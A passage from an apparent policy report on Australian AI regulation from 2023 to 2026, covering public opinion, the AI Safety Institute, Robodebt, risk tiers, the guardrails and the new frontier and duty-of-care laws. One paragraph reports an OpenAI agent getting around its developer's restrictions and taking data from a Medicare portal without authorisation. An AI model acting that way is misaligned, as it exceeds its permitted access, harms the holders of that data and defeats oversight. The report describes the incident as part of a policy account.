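| Noetel and colleagues, early 2024 | 1,141 | Whether preventing the risk should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | 80% agreed |
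| Noetel, 2025 | 933 | Whether they would support a ten-year delay to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would |
| Roy Morgan, October 2025 | 1,413 | Whether AI presents a risk of human extinction within two decades | One in four said yes |
| Australian National University, in Canberra Daily, November 2024 and July 2025 | More than 12,000 across two surveys | How serious each of 15 threats was | Weaponised AI ranked as the most serious |

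Roy Morgan's one in four is consistent with the 80%, because someone may doubt that AI will kill everyone by 2045 and still want governments to guard against it, as most people do with nuclear war. The university's result is about people using AI as a weapon, so it reveals little about views on loss of control, which needs no attacker. Together, the surveys suggest that most Australians wanted precautions against very large AI risks, while far fewer expected extinction soon. They don't show what Australians thought in mid-2023, when the submissions were due.

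### Frontier models and the Bletchley Declaration

The Australian Government's position on frontier models changed between the discussion paper and the interim response. By January 2024, it had concluded that existing regulation did not sufficiently address the risks from these models, and that it needed to consider specific obligations for developing, deploying and using them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said submissions had called for guardrails against "unforeseen risks from powerful 'frontier' models".

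How much the submissions contributed to this is uncertain. The government credited its initial analysis of them, its work across departments, and international discussions such as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in Britain. Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration there in November 2023, three months after the consultation closed. The interim response refers to "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI" in a passage about acting consistently with the declaration, so the summit may have influenced the wording at least as much as the submissions did.

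Through the summit, Australia also agreed with other governments and companies to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, and to support an international scientific report on frontier AI. Bronwyn Fox, CSIRO's chief scientist, joined the report's advisory panel. These commitments went further than the declaration towards the international cooperation that campaigners had asked for in 2023.

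### The AI Safety Institute

Britain and the United States were already setting up AI safety institutes when the interim response came out. Australia signed another international statement, the Seoul Declaration, in May 2024, but did not announce its own institute until November 2025. Australia's ABC News (2026) reported funding of $29.9 million over four years, which is a small budget for an organisation meant to examine the world's most advanced models.

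The institute covers "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how developers build them, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses AI. Gradient Institute proposed a similar distinction in 2023, between development risk and application risk. Good Ancestors asked for an Australian laboratory that would both assess models and build safe ones, but the institute only assesses them.

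The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) said in a briefing that it planned for Australia's AI Safety Institute to start testing frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026. The institute now says its technical specialists work with CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. It also takes part in international exercises that test AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber threats. It has agreements with frontier laboratories and with its British counterpart. Ministers announced the British agreement in the Australian Government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*.

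These arrangements depend on cooperation. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for someone to run the institute, it told applicants that the institute was neither a regulator nor a statutory body. The institute can warn ministers about a dangerous model, but it cannot itself keep the model off the market.

Catastrophic risk still did not seem to be near the top of the government's agenda in July 2026, when ministers announced a series of AI safety priorities. Fraser (2026) lists five: a digital duty of care, privacy reform, safety at work, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and rules for automated decisions by government. Consumer and rights groups had asked for much of this in 2023.

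The agenda then changed because of a breach at Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare statistics portal without authorisation and taken information from it. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The breach was nowhere near a catastrophe, but the agent had got around its developer's restrictions, and Australian officials did not know about it for three months. In 2023, Gradient had to rely on theory when it warned about loss of control, but the government now had an actual case on its own website.

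On 10 November 2026, Albanese announced legislation for an AI safety regulator and for safety and security standards covering every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and maintain security throughout development and deployment. They would also have to notify the government quickly of incidents. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), from the American network ABC News, says these would include "misaligned behavior" (conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of its arrangements for AI cyber breaches, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

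The European Union had agreed on dedicated rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and California already regulates the most advanced ones, as Noetel points out, so Albanese was generous in calling Australia a "first mover". Still, independent evaluation backed by penalties is close to what Gradient and z0u had wanted, and goes well beyond the four requests in the 2023 open letter. The government has not yet set the financial penalties. It also did not specify, at least in the announcement as these outlets reported it, whether the institute will do the testing the new regulator relies on.

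## Whether existing law was enough

The safety regulator that Albanese announced in November 2026 would enforce rules written specifically for AI companies. Three years earlier, most business groups had opposed such legislation. The Australian Government reported in its interim response that submissions "broadly agreed" companies' voluntary commitments were not enough for systems that could cause harm, but that submitters disagreed about how to make those commitments binding. This somewhat overstates the agreement, since the Communications Alliance preferred voluntary or light-touch measures. Industry groups mostly wanted existing laws amended or better explained, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones.

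### Amending old laws or writing a new one

Submissions identified at least ten existing legal frameworks that might need updating or clarifying, according to the government. Some submitters were unsure, for example, whether someone who makes a deepfake can be liable for misleading conduct under consumer law. Others asked whether AI models in clinics created safety risks that health and privacy law did not cover.

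Industry wanted to fix the gaps in existing laws by amending them. It argued that discrimination law, for example, already has a regulator, specialists and decided cases, and that a rule added to it would also apply to a biased manager using a spreadsheet. With a new AI statute, courts would need years to settle what it meant, and a business might have to answer to two regulators for one decision.

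Supporters of new law could see the same list as ten separate projects, with different ministers and timetables and nobody responsible for the whole. They also worried that, even after amendments, most of the law would apply only once someone had been hurt. In January 2024 the government agreed that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harm. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources repeated this finding to a review of online safety law, and asked that any AI rules be consistent with that law.

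Whether Parliament amends existing law or passes a new AI statute matters less than who has the legal duty, when they must carry it out and who checks. Suppose a company sells the same biased hiring software to 40 employers. If the law makes each employer test the software, perhaps none of them can fix the fault. If it makes the seller test before release, one test could find the fault for everyone, though it might miss a problem that appears only among one employer's applicants. Parliament could put the seller's duty in either discrimination law or a new AI statute.

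Amendments are not reliably quicker either. The government began reviewing the Privacy Act in 2020, and Parliament passed a first set of changes in late 2024. Ministers were still consulting on the second set in July 2026, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*.

### The Law Council and the digital platform regulators

The Law Council of Australia, the legal profession's national body, agreed with parts of both arguments. In its summary, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, it said the significant risks of AI justified a "strengthened and precautionary approach" wherever there was evidence that existing law fell short. It opposed a comprehensive AI Act but wanted Parliament to expand current statutes and, where necessary, pass new targeted ones. It thought a voluntary code would not be enough.

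Precaution is compatible with requiring evidence, because a gap in the law can be shown before it leads to harm. For example, a lawyer can show that no statute requires anyone to test a medical chatbot, even if its advice has not yet injured a patient. National Australia Bank also wanted proof of a gap, but it would have allowed only the narrowest rule that closed it.

Other lawyers put more weight on trade and innovation. The Law Society of New South Wales, whose privacy and data committee contributed to the Law Council's submission, asked for an "interoperable framework" that would work alongside other countries' rules and have enough safeguards to balance innovation.

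In practice, the Law Council's position was close to that of some supporters of an AI Act. The Human Technology Institute (2023) also preferred technology-neutral law. It put an AI Act last among its six recommendations, after an assurance framework that would give private companies a structured way to check their AI systems. Some academics were even closer to the Law Council. Allens Hub's *Submission to Industry re safe and responsible AI* (2023) recommends supplementing general laws with guidance on particular technologies, much as the Business Council did. In *Discussion Paper Submission*, Queensland University of Technology researchers wrote that existing regulatory frameworks would "need to evolve".

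DP-REG, the digital platform regulators' forum, consists of the four regulators responsible for competition and consumer protection, communications, privacy, and online safety. Their joint submission of July 2023 explained how the laws they each enforced already applied to AI. In a later submission, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the regulators said they had supported using or strengthening existing frameworks, including through reforms already under discussion. They also said AI might worsen widespread harms they were already trying to reduce.

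Australian regulators can already act against many AI harms. The consumer regulator can take a company to court for misleading customers about an AI product, and the communications regulator can act against spam and some phone scams. The privacy regulator found in 2021 that Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, had broken Australian law by collecting images of people's faces from the internet. The online safety regulator can order the removal of intimate images posted without consent, including altered ones. She also took a man to court for posting deepfake pornography of Australian women, and the Federal Court fined him $343,500 in September 2025.

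Both cases also show that enforcement can be slow or weak. The deepfake case took about two years. The privacy regulator ordered Clearview to delete its Australian images, then stopped pursuing the company in 2024 without announcing that Clearview had complied. The four regulators do not enforce discrimination law, so a woman rejected by biased hiring software would usually have to complain to another body. Although the regulators supported existing frameworks, by October 2024 they were also commenting on ways to make new AI guardrails mandatory (DP-REG, 2024).

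### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt is the best Australian test of the claim that existing law is enough, because it was unlawful from the start and still ran for more than four years.

The government began the Robodebt scheme in 2015. Many welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, and their payments fell as they earned more. The Tax Office had separate records of the annual pay employers reported for each person. When the records seemed to disagree, the system sent the recipient a request to explain, which sometimes meant finding payslips several years old. If the recipient did not or could not explain, the system spread the annual income evenly across the year and treated the average as the person's actual fortnightly earnings.

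In this invented case with a simplified income test, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and the recipient loses 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the full benefit for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income.

| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight out of work |
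|---|---|---|
| What she really earned | $1,600 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Income under averaging | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit the system would allow | No claim to check | $150 |
| False overpayment | None | $350 |

She earned $20,800 over the year, an average of $800 a fortnight. The system subtracts the $100 she may keep, halves the remaining $700 and calculates that each payment was $350 too high. Over 13 payments, that adds up to a debt of $4,550, although she owes nothing. The scheme often added a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to $5,005.

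If she had really earned $800 every fortnight and hidden it, the same calculation would have identified an overpayment. Averaging works for people with steady incomes but is least reliable for those who move in and out of casual work, as many welfare recipients do.

### Which laws the scheme broke

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's entitlement depended on their earnings in particular fortnights, and they owed a debt only if they had received too much. An annual average of their earnings could not prove either. The law also did not allow the government to presume a debt and leave the recipient to disprove it.

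The Federal Court confirmed this in November 2019, in a case that Deanna Amato, a former student, brought with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The government conceded before a trial, and the court declared by consent that officials had no material that could show she owed the debt, and no basis for the penalty. Officials had also taken her tax refund to pay the debt. Across the whole scheme, the government had unlawfully collected about $750 million from about 381,000 people. It later agreed to refund the money.

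### Why those laws did not stop it

Several safeguards should have worked sooner. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The Royal Commission found that the proposal still went to Cabinet without a warning that the law would have to change.

Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. From March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at his level, so other recipients could not easily learn about them. The government did not appeal to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public and harder to ignore. It could accept each loss and keep sending letters to everyone else.

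The Ombudsman also investigated in 2017 but did not report that the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission found that departments had misled his office. Madeleine Masterton, the first recipient to take a test case to the Federal Court, had her debt reduced to zero before the court could rule, so it took Amato's case to force a public answer on whether the scheme was lawful.

The safeguards failed partly because each depended on someone who lacked information, money or a reason to act. A recipient who did not know about the averaging could not challenge it, and a student with a $2,000 debt would not usually hire a barrister. Officials who knew about the legal advice had political reasons to keep quiet.

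### What Robodebt supports

Robodebt supports industry's claim that a statute need not mention AI to cover harmful automation. Welfare law already in force made the scheme unlawful and eventually ended it. But the scheme also shows that a statute can prohibit a harm without preventing it, so listing existing laws does not fully answer a complaint about AI.

Robodebt is strong evidence that outsiders should check a system before an agency uses it to automate decisions, because an expert who read its formula could have found the mistake quickly. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain in plain language how they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated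 decisions.

The case is much weaker evidence for an AI Act. The calculation was simple enough to do on paper, so the case doesn't show how courts would cope with a model whose workings nobody understands. A law limited to AI would not have covered it, as some academics and rights groups had pointed out in 2023. A government also has powers that companies lack, such as taking a person's tax refund, and its ministers can resist pressure in ways that a company with competitors often cannot. A failure to obey welfare law also doesn't show whether discrimination or consumer law is adequate for private business.

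The government's follow-up has been slow. In the interim response, it linked its work on guardrails to the Royal Commission proposals it had accepted. In July 2026, three years after the commission reported, the government was still planning to "develop" a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies.

### Objections to risk tiers

The Australian Government's draft risk tiers were meant to provide checks before harm occurred. The government reported a consensus that a risk-based approach was appropriate, but also seven kinds of objection to it. Two especially important objections were that organisations that assess their own systems will underestimate the risk, and that categories are too crude to capture the context in which people use a system.

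Robodebt illustrates the objection to self-assessment. If the department had needed to place the scheme in a risk tier, the officials who proceeded despite their own lawyers' advice would have influenced the answer, and they could have declared the scheme lawful. Companies also have an incentive to choose a low tier, as the Consumer Policy Research Centre and Reset.Tech had warned.

One reply is that regulators can deter false self-assessments by auditing some of them and punishing companies that cheat. For example, if a company saves $200,000 by choosing a tier that is too low, and a regulator checks one assessment in 20, the fine would have to exceed $4 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. A fine that size may be reasonable for a bank, but a small company could become insolvent. More audits would allow smaller fines, at greater public expense. Outside review of every system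 would avoid the problem, but there would not be enough reviewers if even spam filters had to be checked.

The objection that risk depends on context is harder to answer. A mistake by speech-to-text software is usually harmless in the notes of a staff meeting, but the same mistake in a patient's drug dose could kill the patient. A risk tier based on the type of software would therefore impose too few duties on the hospital or too many on the office.

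Legislators can instead sort AI uses by risk. The European Union drafted a list of high-risk uses, including medical devices, recruitment and border control. Businesses can check a list to see whether the rules cover them, but it may omit uses nobody has thought of yet. Canada's bill left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, and the accompanying documents gave principles such as the severity of possible harm. Principles can cover new uses, but each company has to guess how a regulator will apply them. Combining principles with examples would reduce both problems, though borderline cases would remain.

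Some submitters went further and called categorising risk "reductive and ineffective". But submitters broadly agreed that low-risk AI should not face onerous rules, and a law cannot spare low-risk systems without some way to identify them. General laws let a court consider the full context of a case, but usually only after the harm has occurred. The other, more practical objections on the government's list were that Australia had no legislation to support the tiers and no regulator to administer them, though Parliament could have created both.

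### The ten guardrails

In January 2024, the Australian Government promised only to "consider and consult on" mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, focused on testing, transparency and accountability. It left open whether to introduce the guardrails by amending existing laws or passing a new one.

The details followed on 5 September 2024, in a proposals paper from the industry department. Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have to:

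1. publish a process for accountability
2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of data
4. test models before use and monitor them afterwards
5. allow meaningful human oversight
6. tell people about AI decisions, interactions and content
7. give affected people a way to challenge outcomes
8. share information with others in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
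10. assess and certify that they comply

Several of these match what ADM+S and the Human Rights Commission asked for in 2023, such as attention to data quality and a way to challenge decisions. The paper also proposed treating highly capable general-purpose models as high-risk regardless of how they are used, which partly addressed the complaint that risk tiers don't account for unpredictable models.

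On the same day, the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten guardrails. The first nine were almost the same as in the mandatory version. The tenth asked organisations to consult the people their systems affect, instead of requiring certification. Consultation is useful, but certification was the main protection against companies that overrate their own safety.

The government was still undecided about the legal instrument and offered three options: adding the guardrails to existing laws one at a time, passing a framework statute that other laws would then apply, or passing a full AI Act with its own regulator. In 2023, industry had favoured something like the first option and CHOICE something like the third. The Consumer Policy Research Centre's submission *Mandatory guardrails for AI* (2024) repeated the centre's 2023 request for economy-wide protections, which it wanted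 to underpin whichever option the government chose.

### The National AI Plan

The mandatory guardrails never reached Parliament. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission recommended pausing work on them until the government had finished looking for gaps in existing law. It thought AI-specific rules should be a last resort, much as several business groups had argued in 2023.

In its *National AI Plan* of December 2025, the Australian Government said established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Regulators would look for harms in their own fields, with advice from the new AI Safety Institute, and the government would pass targeted laws where it found a need. The law firm MinterEllison told clients in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that Australia would have no standalone AI Act and would not mandate the guardrails. Piper Alderman said in *Australia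 now has a national AI plan* that the government had officially abandoned them.

The plan included some of the checks for gaps in existing law that business groups had wanted. The Treasury had reviewed consumer law and concluded that Australians had the same strong protections for AI products as for other goods and services, with only minor points to clarify. The academics had been less confident, doubting whether consumer guarantees covered the developer of an underlying model. The medicines regulator had reviewed its rules on medical software, and the health department was reviewing health law more broadly. The government was still analysing whether workplace rules were adequate.

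The government offered businesses guidance. In October 2025, the National AI Centre published six essential practices for adopting AI, with templates for company policies. The government also promised to clarify how product liability, workplace and competition law applied to AI, because many businesses were unsure who would be liable when an AI system caused harm. The Business Council had proposed a similar approach.

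IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that experts were divided, with critics saying existing law was inadequate for high-stakes automated decisions and supporters welcoming the emphasis on innovation. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, complained that the safety plan was little more than "a single dot point". By then, the government had dropped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts, which many submitters had recommended in 2023 and which was one of the least controversial requests.

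Ministers were still using the same language about established laws in April 2026, in the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026).

### The position in late 2026

Three months later, on 15 July 2026, the government changed direction and created an office inside the prime minister's department to design and legislate a national AI standard. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* says the standards will include copyright protections and mandatory energy and water requirements for large data centres. Ministers expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

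The law firm White & Case called this a reversal, concluding in its *Australian AI Update* that the government now thought AI required "purpose-built regulation". That description is fair for data centres and, since November, frontier developers, but less accurate for the uses that the 2024 guardrails would have covered. None of the commitments in these accounts would require an employer to test hiring software or a lender to explain a refusal.

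Ministers published their five consumer safety priorities days after the July speech, on 20 July according to the law firm Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities*. Most of the priorities concern areas that existing law already governs. The Australian Government had said in the National AI Plan that it was considering reforms to tackle algorithmic bias, but the July list does not mention bias. The discussion paper had used biased recruitment as an example of an AI harm, and three years later there was still no new rule on it.

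The Medicare breach then increased support for rules on developers. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a bipartisan parliamentary committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of companies training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents. The committee's final report in November made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Mills's *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (2026) reports that the frontier legislation will contain six obligations and should reach Parliament in early 2027.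 Until it passes, Australia has no binding duties written specifically for frontier developers.

### The digital duty of care

On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including some AI companies, to reduce foreseeable risks before anyone is hurt. *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), from the American network ABC News, says the minimum standards apply to games, apps and AI chatbots. The Australian Government's earlier issues paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), said the duty would cover many generative AI services, including image generators.

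The lower house also extended the bill's definition of harmful material to chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them, though children may still use chatbots. The independent MP Kate Chaney proposed the change and the government supported it, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

The Greens secured an increase in the maximum penalty from $109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. For a company with revenue of $100 billion, that is $5 billion, about 46 times the original limit. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador warned that vaguely defined harms would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. The Human Rights Commission had raised a similar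 worry about misinformation in 2023. A duty with such large penalties could well make companies too cautious.

The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would add this duty by amending the Online Safety Act 2021. Industry had preferred this kind of instrument, but the duty, a preventive rule that covers chatbots, is much stricter than the guidance industry had wanted. The other rules in the table below also came from changes to existing statutes or from powers under them.

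### Harms that gained binding rules

Few of the proposed rules were adopted, and most of those cover less than submitters had requested. The government promised a bill on misinformation in its interim response, but withdrew it in November 2024 after it failed to win enough support in the Senate. The new privacy rule requires an organisation to describe in its privacy policy the kinds of significant decisions that its computer programs make or substantially help to make, and the personal information those programs use. A rejected loan applicant could learn from the policy that the lender uses software, but would not receive the personal notice, reason or right of appeal that the Human Rights Commission had requested.

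The last column names groups that asked for something similar in 2023. Their requests came before the rules but did not necessarily cause them. Many of these reforms had other supporters, and some were already under way when the consultation opened.

| Harm | Binding rule | Date | Who had asked for something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of adults, shared without consent | A criminal offence with up to six years in prison, or seven if the person who shares the image also made it | In force since September 2024 | Insurtech Australia; Australian Human Rights Commission |
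| Child abuse and pro-terror material made with generative AI | Enforceable industry standards under the Online Safety Act | In force since December 2024 | No group discussed here; the online safety regulator was already replacing the codes it had rejected |
| Serious invasions of privacy | A right to sue over intentional or reckless invasions | In force since June 2025 | UNSW Allens Hub, which wanted a broader right |
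| Automated decisions that people do not know about | Disclosure in privacy policies | Starts on 10 December 2026 | CHOICE; Digital Rights Watch; Australian Human Rights Commission |
| Harmful chatbots and other foreseeable online harms | The digital duty of care | Passed on 25 November 2026; in the September draft, the main parts would start 12 months after assent | Australian Human Rights Commission, on chatbots; Consumer Policy Research Centre, which wanted a general safety duty |
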